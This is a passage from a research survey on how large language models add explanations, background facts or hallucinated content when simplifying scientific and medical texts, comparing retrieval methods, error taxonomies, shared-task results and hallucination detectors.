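Scores for support from the source fell in most comparisons, but adding a true definition from Wikipedia can also lower them. Ming, Guo and Kilicoglu (2025) therefore left such measures out of their evaluation in *Towards Knowledge-Guided Biomedical Lay Summarization using Large Language Models*. In the radiology experiment, however, some of the fall reflects real errors, since Evgin and colleagues inspected the retrieved material and found irrelevant entries. The patients' main findings mostly remained. A separate measure that compares findings with those in the reference fell only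 from 0.934 to 0.922 for the fine-tuned BioBART.

Evgin and colleagues also tried giving the models a list of the medical terms in the report, without definitions. For Qwen without fine-tuning, this lowered the grade level from 6.6 to 6.4 and raised FENICE from 0.32 to 0.41. The list helped this model more than definitions did.

Retrieval looks better in some studies where the system answers patients directly instead of simplifying a text. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, retrieval raised a small Llama model's average score for correctness from 5.39 to 6.24 and for clarity from 4.94 to 5.77. ChatGPT-4.0 scored higher on both without retrieval, at 6.82 and 6.68, so a stronger model may have less to gain. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Versus GPT-4o for Patient-Facing Gynecological Cancer Information* found that retrieval improved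 the overall quality of GPT-4o's output, mainly through better source attribution. Retrieval doesn't reliably make answers easier to read. In *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support*, an unmodified model's answers had a grade level of 9.7, while versions with retrieval, fine-tuning or both gave much shorter answers with grade levels from 10.6 to 11.8.

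A system can also search the source document itself. Lin and Yu (2025), in *LaySummX at BioLaySumm*, used a paper's abstract as the query to find related passages in its full text. Combined with fine-tuning, this improved relevance and factuality scores while keeping readability competitive. Searching the full text can recover a fact that the abstract leaves out, but not a definition that the paper omits on the assumption that every reader knows it.

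### Definitions and interpretations

The definition of "artery" in the children's article about mummies is easy to fetch, because the term is a single word that any dictionary defines and the program only has to choose the anatomical sense. But the editor then added, "The artery could show if the person had been healthy or not." A search could find that hardened arteries are a sign of disease, but the model would have to connect this with what the scans of the mummies might reveal.

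*Elaborative Simplification* includes a harder case, from an article about smoking in Philadelphia. A health official says smoking is more common among poor people, and the editor adds that being poor "can be very hard on a person's mind". No word in the passage needs defining, so a program that looks for difficult terms would have nothing to search for. If it searched for "poverty" anyway, it would find definitions and statistics, but not the sentence the editor added.

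A question would make a better query. "Why do poor people smoke more?" might lead to research on stress, tobacco advertising or access to help with quitting. All of these explanations could be true, and the editor's choice of stress is an interpretation of the article. Retrieved research could support a general link between poverty and stress without showing that this link explains smoking in Philadelphia. GPT-2's best attempt, "It can make them feel guilty", is also an interpretation, but nothing in the passage supports it.

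Many additions fall between these two cases:

| What the editor added | What a program could fetch | What the model must still work out |
|---|---|---|
| An artery is a tube that carries blood | A dictionary definition | Which sense of the word applies |
| Millions of people visit the National Mall each year | Visitor numbers from an encyclopedia | Why this fact helps here |
| There are no nets below the tightrope walker | A news report on his performances | That readers will wonder what happens if he falls |
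| Being poor is hard on the mind | Research on poverty and stress | Whether stress is a fair reading of the article |

Searching beyond dictionaries would help with some of these additions, but an interpretation also requires reasoning about the article.

### Wrong, unused and irrelevant facts

To explain a term using retrieved text, a system must choose a suitable term, find the right sense, use the passage and state it correctly. If it has a 90% chance of succeeding at each step, and these chances are independent, only about 66% of its explanations will succeed (0.9⁴).

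Finding the wrong sense of a term is a particular risk in medicine, where abbreviations are common. *Evaluating Expert-Layperson Agreement in Identifying Jargon Terms in Electronic Health Record Notes* gives the example of "MAP", which can mean muscle action potential or mean arterial pressure. LayForge takes the shortest entry from the first available vocabulary on a fixed list, regardless of the surrounding text. Evgin and colleagues found Wikipedia entries for terms with the same spelling but a different meaning. Their program saves each definition for reuse, so one wrong match could affect many later reports.

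A wrong match may also explain why GPT-4, in Guo and colleagues' experiment, wrote that the Zika virus "affects a protein-coding gene" in a fruit fly. This reads like a database entry for a gene with a similar name. Having the model write definitions from memory wouldn't necessarily avoid the problem. *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025) reports that models are less aware of a word's different senses when they write definitions in simplified language.

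One safeguard is to reject weak matches. *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives* (2026) describes a system that fetches at most three lay definitions and discards any whose term has a cosine similarity to the query below 0.12. This would exclude unrelated terms but not the wrong meaning of "MAP", because the system compares the query only with the term, which is the same for both meanings. Searching with the surrounding sentence and comparing it with the definitions would give the system a better chance of choosing the right meaning.

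It is harder to establish how often a model fails to use a good passage. Comparing average scores with and without retrieval doesn't show which sentences came from the retrieved text. A more direct test would be to change a fact in the passage and check whether the explanation changes too. The passage's position may matter, since *Lost-in-the-Later* found that models underuse information that comes late in their input. Guo and colleagues put their Wikipedia definitions after the source, while Goldsack and colleagues put theirs before it, but the two experiments differ too much to show whether the order mattered.

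A model is sometimes right to ignore a passage, as with LayForge's definition of muscle weakness, but telling it to do so may not be enough. Evgin and colleagues instructed their models to disregard unrelated definitions, yet the FENICE scores suggest that unsupported information still entered some summaries. Their models were very small, and a stronger one might follow the instruction better.

*PlainQAFact* (2025) uses retrieval to check finished summaries against an encyclopedia, but this won't necessarily remove irrelevant facts, because they can be true. Ming and colleagues also encountered irrelevant facts, though their model didn't retrieve any passages. They trained it to predict a paper's subject headings and use them to guide what background it provided from memory. General headings such as "Animals" could lead it to write background that was too broad or irrelevant. They therefore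 kept only the most specific heading in each branch of the subject tree, so a paper about rabbits kept "Rabbits" and lost "Animals". The average grade level was 10.4 with this filter, 10.5 with all the headings and 10.7 without any.

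## What large language models add when they simplify, 2023–2026

By 2023 many researchers had stopped training small models on pairs of texts and were prompting large language models to simplify instead. The large models could add explanations that BART and T5 left out, but they could also invent things more convincingly. Distinguishing explanations from inventions required finer labels than those in the 2022 audit.

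### Counting good edits as well as bad ones

In *Dancing Between Success and Failure* (2023), Heineman and colleagues objected to evaluations that count only errors, because they favour generic output over a more creative rewrite with a small flaw. A system that never explains anything does well on such evaluations. They therefore sorted edits into 21 types, including both improvements and errors. Their annotators marked about 19,000 edits in 840 simplifications by eleven language models and two people. Large language models succeeded at many types of edit but often failed when they paraphrased or generalised, which are faults in restating the source rather than adding to it.

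A 2024 German study by Hewett and colleagues focused on additions. According to Alshatti and colleagues, it used Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, both as released and after fine-tuning on German texts for language learners. It used different prompts to request elaborations in general, background, or information tied to the context. A developer can thus request a particular kind of explanation in the prompt, without the specificity labels that Srikanth and Li used to choose among GPT-2's sentences.

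### Additions in set notation

In *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification* (2025), Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor treat a text as a set of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "artery, moves, blood". F_src contains the facts in the source, F_gen those in the generated text, and F_imp those that matter to the intended readers, including any definitions they need that are missing from the source. In the formulas below, ∩ means "and also in" and \ means "but not in".

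- Clarification = F_gen ∩ F_imp \ F_src
- Potential clarification = F_imp \ F_src \ F_gen
- Out-of-scope generation = F_gen \ F_imp

A clarification adds new and important information, like the definition of "artery" in the children's article. A potential clarification is an explanation that readers need but neither text provides. Vendeville and colleagues do not count a missing explanation as an error, so a model that explains nothing can still be counted as error-free.

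Vendeville and colleagues describe out-of-scope generation as facts that are new and unimportant, but their printed formula does not require the facts to be new, so it also includes unimportant facts that the model kept from the source. Subtracting the set of source facts, F_src, as well would exclude these. The formula also includes false statements, because Vendeville and colleagues assume that every important fact is true, which places all false statements outside the set of important facts, F_imp.

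A false statement on the topic is a faithfulness hallucination if it contradicts the source and a factuality hallucination if it doesn't. An added definition that is true is neither, although Maynez and colleagues would have called it an extrinsic hallucination. The table gives examples of the classes, based on an invented source sentence: "The team examined 40 mummies in a 64-slice scanner and found hardened arteries in 14."

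| Statement in the output | In the source | Important | Intended class | Caught by F_gen \ F_imp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourteen of the mummies had hardened arteries. | Yes | Yes | No error | No |
| The scanner was a 64-slice model. | Yes | No | No error | Yes |
| An artery is a tube that moves blood through the body. | No | Yes | Clarification | No |
| Many museums display mummies. | No | No | Out-of-scope generation | Yes |
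| None of the mummies had hardened arteries. | No | No | Faithfulness hallucination | Yes |
| An artery is a bone that protects the heart. | No | No | Factuality hallucination | Yes |

The annotators presumably worked from the written definitions, so the faulty formula may have had little effect on their counts. But the definition of out-of-scope generation is a separate problem because it covers opinions about the source, questions about it, translations of it and "a completion of the source document (more information)". In the published example, a simplified sentence about self-driving cars goes on to discuss the talking car in a David Hasselhoff television series. A strict annotator could also treat a helpful definition of a term as "more information", and had no separate label for clarifications.

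### Error rates in the systems of 2024

Vendeville and colleagues applied these labels to sentences that competitors had simplified for SimpleText 2024, a contest on scientific text. The sources were abstracts in fields such as medicine, telecoms and artificial intelligence, and all the systems used large language models. Ten annotators made 2,659 annotations, 69% of which recorded at least one error of some kind. The table lists the labels that concern content, with examples paraphrased from the annotation scheme.

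| Label | Example | Annotations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of informative content | Leaving out one of two independent arguments | 19.56 |
| Out-of-scope generation | Adding a remark about a television series | 15.72 |
| Faithfulness hallucination | Researchers are "not at all" interested in self-driving cars, when the source says they are | 13.54 |
| Overgeneralisation | "Prevents diseases" for a vaccine that prevents measles in children | 11.51 |
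| Topic shift | Explaining what simplification is instead of simplifying | 5.72 |
| Overspecification | "Polar bears" for "wildlife" | 5.11 |
| Factuality hallucination | Self-driving cars can fly | 0.86 |

Four of these labels describe material that the model added: out-of-scope generation, topic shift, overspecification and factuality hallucination. Because a sentence can have several labels, the share with an addition could range from 15.7%, if the labels overlapped as much as possible, to 27.4%, if they never overlapped. So between a sixth and a quarter of the annotations probably recorded an addition that the annotator considered a fault. This excludes contradictions of the source, random strings and leftover pieces of the prompt.

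The figure of 0.86%, or 23 annotations, covers only statements that conflicted with general knowledge, so the share of sentences with false additions may be higher. Annotators could not use general knowledge to identify an invented date for a clinical trial, or the wrong "current to" date that BART wrote in its Cochrane summaries. An annotator who noticed such a detail might have labeled it out of scope or left it unlabeled.

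The annotators also disagreed a great deal. Five of them labelled the same 104 items, and Vendeville and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa was 0.02 for information errors, the group that contains topic shift and both kinds of hallucination, and 0.26 for the group that includes out-of-scope generation. All five agreed on whether an item had an information error 47% of the time, but five people who each flagged a random 14% of the items would agree about as often (0.86⁵ is 0.47). When items appeared twice, one annotator labelled them consistently only 56% of the time.

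The 13.54% and 15.72% figures are therefore rough, and they are averages over systems of very uneven quality. In 5% of annotations the output included random words or numbers, and in nearly 4% the model went on to produce unwanted text such as another question or source. These errors are as much a sign of a badly configured system as of a model that cannot simplify. The organisers nonetheless took additions seriously enough to call the 2025 contest "Simplify Scientific Text (and Nothing More)".

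### Medical abstracts in plain language

Ondov and colleagues' competition on medical abstracts looks much more encouraging. Besides replacing difficult terms, competitors could rewrite whole abstracts for the public, sentence by sentence. Experts in science writing rated the results as −1, 0 or 1, and the organisers converted the averages to a scale from 0 to 100. In 2023 one rating, term accuracy, measured whether the substitutes and explanations for expert terms were correct. Such evidence about whether explanations are true is rare, although the rating does not separate explanations from simple substitutes. Another rating, faithfulness, measured whether the points in the output matched those in the source.

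The table shows some of the 2023 systems. The first five rows come from one round of ratings and the last two from a later round with different raters.

| Written by | Fluency | Term accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, given earlier sentences as context | 93.5 | 91.2 | 94.0 |
| GPT-4, given one example | 93.5 | 88.3 | 90.6 |
| BART, with control tokens | 91.6 | 64.2 | 70.5 |
| Falcon, an open model with 7 billion parameters | 87.0 | 42.7 | 18.8 |
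| BioBART, without further training | 18.2 | 22.0 | 9.0 |
| GPT-3.5 again (later round) | 98.7 | 96.9 | 96.6 |
| Human writers, average of four (later round) | 97.1 | 95.8 | 96.3 |

GPT-3.5 was about as faithful as the human writers. It scored 0.3 points higher, but the raters judged faithfulness on only three sentences per abstract, or about 120 in all, so the difference is less than half a sentence. The human writers' scores ranged from 93 to 99. There is good evidence, however, that GPT-3.5 explained and replaced terms far more accurately than BART, which wrote almost as fluently.

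Ondov and colleagues conclude that the most fluent systems were generally also highly factual. This is true of the best systems, but fluency is a poor guide to accuracy in a particular text. Falcon scored 87 for fluency and 19 for faithfulness. When simplifying an abstract about an eye study, it repeatedly mentioned 100 eyes, a number that is not in the source. The organisers used a program to match Falcon's sentences to the source's, and bad matches may have lowered its score, but they would not explain the invented details.

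Even the system that matched the human writers made one serious error. GPT-3.5 received the abstract one sentence at a time, with each original sentence followed by its simple version. After simplifying the second sentence of one abstract, it continued the pattern and made up more pairs. The result read like the rest of the abstract, with numbers that were consistent with one another but fictional. The organisers did not search all the outputs for such cases, so nobody knows how common they were, and an average score of 96 does little to protect a patient who reads one.

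In 2024 the experts rated every sentence from 19 systems on all 400 abstracts. A single new accuracy rating replaced term accuracy and faithfulness. Accuracy scores ranged from 74.4, for a version of Llama 3.1 with default settings, to 97.7, for a version of BART fine-tuned on Cochrane summaries and instructed to rephrase each sentence. The BART system's output was also among the hardest to read, scoring 48.8 for simplicity. GPT-4o, prompted repeatedly until its output was satisfactory, scored 93.1 for accuracy and 92.3 for simplicity.

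### Why the two competitions seem to disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from how the organisers present their results. Vendeville and colleagues report the share of annotations with an error, whereas Ondov and colleagues report average ratings and highlight the best systems. To put the first measure on the scale of the second, suppose that 13.54% of sentences are unfaithful and the rest are perfect. The average score would be 86.5 if every unfaithful sentence received the lowest rating, and 93.2 if each received the middle rating. The 19 systems of 2024 had an average accuracy of 90.6, which lies between the two. The typical systems in the two competitions may therefore have been about equally reliable at avoiding contradictions of the source.

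Differences in definition explain more of the gap. Accuracy raters judge whether the output reflects the source, and they need not penalize a true remark about a television car, which the SimpleText annotations count as an error. The medical competition also allowed systems to explain difficult terms, so its raters had reason to welcome additions that the SimpleText annotators might have marked as out of scope.

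Irrelevant additions in the medical abstracts would probably have lowered the brevity rating rather than the accuracy rating. Brevity scores ran from 37.8 to 87.6, far lower than those for accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given seven examples, scored 95.4 for accuracy and 37.8 for brevity. Low brevity scores will reflect both wordy phrasing and unneeded information, which the rating does not distinguish.

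The sources also differed. A medical abstract contains many terms with standard definitions, and models are trained on many explanations of diabetes or the duodenum. A sentence from a telecoms paper may describe a method that hardly anyone else has written about, so the training data would contain little about it.

### When the prompt asks for an explanation

If additions are risky, asking for more of them should make the output less accurate. Two of the 2024 entries in the medical competition come close to testing this. Both came from the same team and used GPT-4o mini. In one, the prompt included guidelines on how to adapt an abstract. In the other, a second copy of the model played a "smart 13-14 year old student" who asked about anything unclear, and the model then revised its text using the relevant answers.

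| GPT-4o mini | Accuracy | Completeness | Simplicity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With guidelines | 94.5 | 85.9 | 89.1 | 79.3 |
| With a student's questions | 89.9 | 84.3 | 84.2 | 76.2 |

The version that answered questions was worse on every measure, including simplicity, which the questions were supposed to improve. On this scale, a loss of 4.6 points for accuracy means that between 5% and 9% more sentences had a fault, if none was downgraded twice. The model may have to supply each answer from memory, so we would expect some loss. But the guidelines may also have helped the other version, and this comparison cannot separate their effect from that of the questions.

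Another pair of entries used Llama 3, one with passages retrieved from Wikipedia and a second source, and one without. Accuracy was nearly the same (94.3 with the passages and 93.7 without), but simplicity was 69.7 with the passages and 83.6 without. The passages seem to have made the text harder to follow without making it less accurate.

Models seem to explain a chosen term no less accurately than they rewrite a sentence. One team used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral Large in both parts of the competition. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 95.6 for the accuracy of its replacements and explanations and 95.4 for its rewritten abstracts. Mistral Large scored 93.4 for replacements and about 88 for abstracts. The comparison is rough because the two tasks covered different material, but it provides no evidence that asking a model to explain a particular term leads it to make things up.

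Alshatti and colleagues compared two prompts on the same two models and 100 news passages. The models were small, at about 7 billion parameters each, with one based on Mistral and the other on Qwen. They chose these models because the quality of their output varied widely. One prompt described the task and asked for a relevant new sentence that would help the reader. The other gave the model a question that an annotator had written for the editor's own explanation. Three people judged whether each sentence was cohesive, meaning relevant, consistent, not misleading and not a repetition, and then rated how informative the cohesive ones were.

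| Sentences from | Prompt | Cohesive | Uninformative | Somewhat informative | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-based model | Description | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Mistral-based model | Question | 31 | 12 | 13 | 6 |
| Qwen-based model | Description | 37 | 9 | 15 | 13 |
| Qwen-based model | Question | 53 | 18 | 28 | 7 |
| Newsela's editors | – | 95 | 18 | 52 | 25 |

Both models wrote more cohesive text when given a question, but the text was not always more useful. The Qwen-based model wrote 13 informative sentences from the description and only 7 from the questions, perhaps because narrow questions lead to narrow answers. The raters agreed poorly about informativeness, though, so a difference of six sentences is weak evidence.

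When the small models failed to add a suitable sentence, they more often repeated text than invented something. Of the 190 sentences that all three judges rejected, Alshatti and colleagues found that 103 repeated text, 59 did not fit the context logically and 27 contained hallucinations. However, the judges were not asked to look up facts, so they could have rated a false explanation as cohesive if it suited the passage.

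Some researchers instruct the model not to invent anything. *Improving patient communication and understanding of medical reports through text simplification* used prompts telling ChatGPT to keep all the clinically relevant information in five medical documents and to add nothing fabricated. Because every document received this instruction, the study can't show what effect it had. A proper test of whether asking for explanations changes what a model adds would give one model the same sources with and without that request, keep the requested length constant, and have someone check each addition for truth and relevance. A second test would change only the requested length. None of the comparisons above does either.

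### What medical studies measured

Medical researchers have tested large language models on patients' documents more than on any other kind of text, but they have often measured readability, which doesn't show whether a model has added unsupported information. A readability score would improve even if the added information were an invented diagnosis in short words. *Automated Approaches of Text Simplification of Patient Education Materials*, a review of 31 studies, found that the models consistently improved readability scores but often missed the requested school grade level. In *Multidimensional evaluation of large language models in radiology report readability* (2026), which used 320 radiology reports and then involved 800 patients, all three models made the reports significantly more readable.

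Studies in which experts judge accuracy have more mixed results. In *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries*, twelve medical experts rated summaries that a model had simplified either from the full text at once or one segment at a time. The table shows the percentage of the 60 ratings for each method in which the expert agreed with the description.

| Prompt | Correct | Complete | Harmless | Comprehensible to patients |
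|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 85 | 78 | 83 | 88 |
| One segment at a time | 80 | 92 | 88 | 97 |

In 15% to 20% of ratings, experts did not agree that the summary was correct, though some of these ratings may have been neutral. Summaries produced by working through segments were more complete, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and they were no more correct. The correctness ratings cover distortions as well as additions, so they do not measure how often the model added something false.

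In one of two 2026 studies that looked for hallucinations directly, two neuroradiologists checked simplified brain-imaging reports for omissions, hallucinations and imprecise statements. They found few clinically relevant errors, according to MGRI Blog's *Using AI to Simplify Neuroradiology Reports Without Losing Accuracy*, which gives no rates. The simplified reports also had a more neutral and less frightening tone. That is welcome when a finding is harmless, but the tone could have come either from plainer wording or from reassurance that the radiologist never gave.

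In the other study, from Carlos III University of Madrid (UC3M), Martínez, Sánchez-Gómez and Moreno fine-tuned and tested four families of small models, with up to 7 billion parameters. They used 50 medical reports in Spanish, each with three plain-language versions by accessibility experts, and measured simplification, similarity of meaning, factual consistency, readability and environmental impact. According to UC3M's *Nuevas herramientas de IA para simplificar informes médicos y mejorar la comunicación*, every family produced clinical hallucinations, meaning it invented data or altered data from the original report. Every family also left out clinical details that patients should know and wrote some disjointed text. The university's account doesn't include how often these errors occurred. Fine-tuning on expert adaptations did not eliminate them from small models, which hospitals may prefer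 because they can run them on their own computers.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, researchers at a hospital in Split, Croatia, randomly assigned 133 people with breast cancer to read plain-language summaries written either by ChatGPT-4o in Croatian (66 patients) or by Cochrane (67 patients). The summaries covered two Cochrane reviews, one about exercise during treatment and the other about psychological support. The researchers measured whether patients intended to follow the advice, how much they understood, how far they trusted the text, how clear they found it and how confident they felt about deciding.

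ChatGPT's and Cochrane's summaries did not differ significantly overall. An unplanned analysis supported the conclusion that they were equivalent for everything except confidence. Patients who read ChatGPT's summary of the review on psychological support felt more confident than those who read Cochrane's.

The trial provides decent evidence that a ChatGPT summary can serve patients about as well as a published Cochrane summary. But Cochrane's summaries are not a very demanding standard. Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker (2025), in *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, note that the summaries are generally difficult to read and do not always follow Cochrane's guidelines. The trial's 133 patients also read only two summaries by ChatGPT, far too few to estimate how often it adds something false.

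Comprehension scores would not necessarily expose an unsupported claim. If a summary says that exercise halves the risk of relapse but the review did not find this, a patient who remembers the claim has still understood the summary. Patients' trust and confidence could rise, since an invented figure can make a vague conclusion sound definite. A trial that also had experts check each statement against the review could measure both the benefit and the harm.

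### Newer models

Most of the systems in these counts date from 2023 and 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 9,448 items. The items covered four kinds of failure: wrong knowledge, missing knowledge, faulty reasoning and disregard of instructions. The reasoning group includes 257 items on simplification and 642 on summarisation, along with mathematics, programming and logic. The benchmark defines the hallucination rate as 100 minus the model's score, so a wrong answer to a mathematics problem counts as a hallucination.

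| Model | All four kinds (%) | Reasoning, including simplification (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13.9 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.3 | 17.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.9 | 24.7 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 18.7 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 22.2 | 26.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.0 | 54.0 |

On the reasoning group, the best models failed about a third as often as Llama 3 8B, which some of the 2024 competitors had used. The improvement over GPT-4o was smaller, and GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-4o overall. We can reasonably expect a newer model to misreport its source less often than the systems of 2024 did. The benchmark is much weaker evidence about additions, because it combines simplification with many other tasks and does not record whether a simplified text contained anything new. A stronger model might make fewer false additions but more additions overall, because it has more knowledge to draw on for explanations.

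## Judging whether an addition is supported, true and useful, 2022–2026

More explanations are an improvement only if a simplifier is allowed to add anything, and researchers disagree about whether it is. Their views determine which sentences they label as mistakes, and so which mistakes an automatic check trained on those labels learns to detect.

### Whether a simplifier should add anything

SimpleText, the contest on scientific text, is part of CLEF, a European forum that runs shared tests of software for searching and processing text. *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Track* (2026) and *CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) both have the subtitle "Simplify Scientific Text (and Nothing More)".

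One argument against adding anything to a simplified abstract is that people who need one usually can't check it against the original, so they will take every sentence as something the researchers wrote. Even a true addition then leads readers to credit the researchers with a statement they never made, and a false one may look just as convincing. Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues explain in *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2* that when a system simplifies one sentence at a time, the model may finish the sentence and then continue with whatever would probably come next in such an abstract. The false additions this produces are hard to spot because they are coherent.

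Whole sentences with no basis in the source were common in the simplifications that teams submitted in 2024. In 17 of the 36 sets, at least a tenth of the source sentences led to one, and in seven sets at least half did. One system, simplifying an abstract about enlarging images, added that the methods "are designed to help people with mental health problems". It also added that the results were inconclusive, a less obvious addition that a reader would probably believe.

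However, a text written for a child is inadequate if it leaves "artery" unexplained, even if it is faithful to the source. Maynez and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers had reached no consensus on whether to tolerate true additions. They argued that a good summary for a particular audience should reflect an understanding of both the audience and the subject. The contest's 2025 references, which come from Cochrane's plain-language summaries, also support additions. In one pair, the abstract says only that the evidence is very uncertain, while the human version also advises readers to interpret the result "with caution". A system that learned to add such advice could gain points for matching the reference in one SimpleText task and lose them for overgeneration in another.

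Part of the dispute is about terminology. Wu and colleagues want models to elaborate, but they call every elaboration a hallucination because it is not in the original text. It may be more useful to distinguish statements about the study from statements about the world. A strict rule against additions treats an invented result and a definition of "artery" alike, although the invented result is dangerous in a medical summary even if it is plausible, and the definition adds no information about what the researchers did.

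### Unsupported names and dates that are true

In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) found that much unsupported content was true and that it could give readers useful background. An earlier study found that over 90% of BERTS2S's hallucinations were erroneous, but the two studies counted differently. Cao and colleagues assessed individual entities, such as names and dates, while the earlier study accepted a summary as true only if all three annotators judged it true.

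Their method separates true from false entities with two masked language models, which are trained to fill in hidden words. It hides an entity in the summary and compares the probability each model assigns to it. The pretrained model gives a prior probability, based on general knowledge and the rest of the summary. The other model, fine-tuned to use the article as well, gives a posterior probability.

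One summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, a year the article left out. To use made-up numbers, the prior probability of "2016" might be 0.15, because several years would fit, and the posterior 0.70, because the article names the candidates. The rise suggests that the article points to 2016 without stating it. The invented politician "Zac Goldwin" would probably get a very low probability from both models. The two probabilities are therefore more informative than a search for the entity in the article, which would reject both "2016" and "Zac Goldwin".

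The detector did far better than two simpler methods and correlated strongly with human judgements. When Cao and colleagues used it as a reward in further training, the summaries became more factual without copying more from the articles. However, the detector checks only entities, so it could not assess a definition of "artery" or an explanation of why poor people smoke more. A probability also reflects what a model has learned, which can include common misconceptions.

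### Checking a sentence against its source

The usual check for other kinds of statement is an entailment model. Given two texts, it estimates the probability that the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Marturi and Elwazzan (2025), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches*, describe how they used one in SimpleText 2025:

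1. Cut the source abstract into passages of 100 words, each sharing 50 words with the one before.
2. Compare the simplified sentence with every passage.
3. Keep the highest probability of entailment and the highest probability of contradiction.

Without the overlap, a cut might separate a statement from the words that support it. Keeping the highest score makes sense because one supporting passage is enough. But a sentence that combines facts from the beginning and end of a long abstract may get a low score, since no single passage implies all of it.

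Marturi and Elwazzan combined this with three other signals. A BERT classifier classified the sentence by its wording alone, and a second model measured how similar the sentence was to the closest passage. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, rated the sentence for unsupported content, overgeneralisation, contradiction and vagueness. A small neural network turned the eight resulting numbers into a single decision.

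### Checking it against outside knowledge

An entailment check should reject the definition of "artery" in the mummy article because nothing in the original implies it. To accept true additions, a program needs evidence from outside the original. It can run the same entailment model on retrieved passages. Liu and colleagues rechecked lay summaries against Wikipedia this way, and the SummaC score of the human-written summaries in SciNews rose from 45 to 82.

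*PlainQAFact* uses questions instead. A check of this kind works roughly as follows:

1. Pick out a piece of information in the added sentence, such as "blood" in "An artery is a tube that moves blood through the body".
2. Write a question with that answer, such as "What does an artery move?"
3. Fetch passages on the subject from an outside collection.
4. Answer the question from those passages.
5. Compare the two answers.

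If an encyclopedia also gives "blood", the statement passes. If the summary had called an artery a bone, the question "What is an artery?" would produce "a bone" from the summary and "a blood vessel" from the encyclopedia, so the statement would fail. The comparison has to allow for different wording, because "a tube" and "a blood vessel" are both acceptable answers but share no important word.

The method needs no human-written summary to compare against, which is useful because good ones are often unavailable for medical texts. However, it can only check statements that its collection covers. With a medical encyclopedia, the program can confirm what arteries do, but not that a particular tightrope walker performs without nets. If it finds no answer, its evidence is incomplete and the statement may still be true.

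### Finding unsupported sentences in SimpleText 2025

Task 2 of SimpleText 2025 had three parts: finding sentences with unsupported content, naming the kind of error, and simplifying without adding anything. Nine teams submitted 66 sets of results.

For the first part, the organisers created the labels with a program that aligned each simplified sentence with the source word by word. If more than 10% of a simplified sentence's words could not be aligned, the sentence was labelled "spurious". Three new words in a twenty-word sentence would be enough, and a good simplification may contain that many. About 90% of the test sentences were spurious by this rule.

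Labelling every sentence spurious would therefore be right 90% of the time and give an F1 score of 0.95. The table compares this with some of the submitted systems. The last column is calculated from the published results. Each system answered only yes or no, so its reported AUROC score is the average of the share of spurious sentences it caught and the share of sound ones it accepted. Rounding makes the last column uncertain by a point or two.

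| Method | Had the source | Accuracy | F1 | Spurious sentences caught (%) | Sound sentences accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call everything spurious | No | 0.90 | 0.95 | 100 | 0 |
| BERT classifier | No | 0.91 | 0.95 | 97 | 31 |
| Logistic regression | No | 0.77 | 0.86 | 79 | 61 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.27 | 0.35 | 21 | 83 |
| Cross-encoder, trained on pairs of texts | Yes | 0.98 | 0.99 | 99 | 91 |
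| Hand-written rules | Yes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 95 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 as a judge | Yes | 0.74 | 0.84 | 76 | 60 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.70 | 0.81 | 71 | 67 |
| Entailment model | Yes | 0.35 | 0.46 | 31 | 75 |

Imbalance in the data explains most of the high accuracy that Vendeville and colleagues report for detecting overgeneration without the source, though they say only that it may partly explain it. The BERT classifier was only one point more accurate than labelling every sentence spurious, and it rejected about two-thirds of the sound sentences. Logistic regression had a much lower F1 score but was better at telling spurious sentences from sound ones. Some additions are recognizable without the source, such as a leftover "Here's the simplified sentence", but an invented trial date looks much like a real one.

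At least one system in the condition without sources still used source text. Marturi and Elwazzan searched a pool of source abstracts for the five passages closest to each sentence and gave these to their entailment model. The model was right 45% of the time with these passages, compared with 35% when it had the correct abstract.

The nearly perfect results with the source are weaker evidence than they seem, because a program made the labels by comparing words, and another program can do well by learning to repeat that comparison. Nobody labelled whether the unaligned words made a sentence false. The rules in the table even relied on features of how the organisers had built the data.

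This also makes the entailment model's poor score hard to interpret. If a simplification replaces "commence" with "start" and "purchase" with "buy", an entailment model should accept it, even though the labels might count that as a miss. But the model clearly made mistakes of its own, because it also rejected about a quarter of the sound sentences, which were almost word for word from the source.

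### Naming the error

The second part used 2,659 sentences that people had labelled with the 14 error types from *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*. Systems trained instead on 42,392 sentences to which errors had been deliberately added using programs and language models.

The best F1 score for recognising a sentence with no errors was 0.76. Scores for identifying the type of error were much lower, even though the organisers merged the types into four groups for scoring. The best were 0.47 for output in the wrong form, 0.37 for faults in the simplification itself, 0.32 for fluency and 0.30 for information errors, which include false statements. Seven of the 18 listed systems all scored 0.404 on error-free sentences, apparently because each gave the same answer for every sentence.

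Even identifying the correct error group would not tell an editor what to do, because the group for faults in the simplification includes both out-of-scope additions, which an editor would delete, and lost information, which an editor would restore. People barely agreed on some of these labels, which partly explains the systems' low scores. Vendeville and colleagues suggest using software to set aside the error-free sentences and having people judge a sample of the rest.

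### Systems that tried to add nothing

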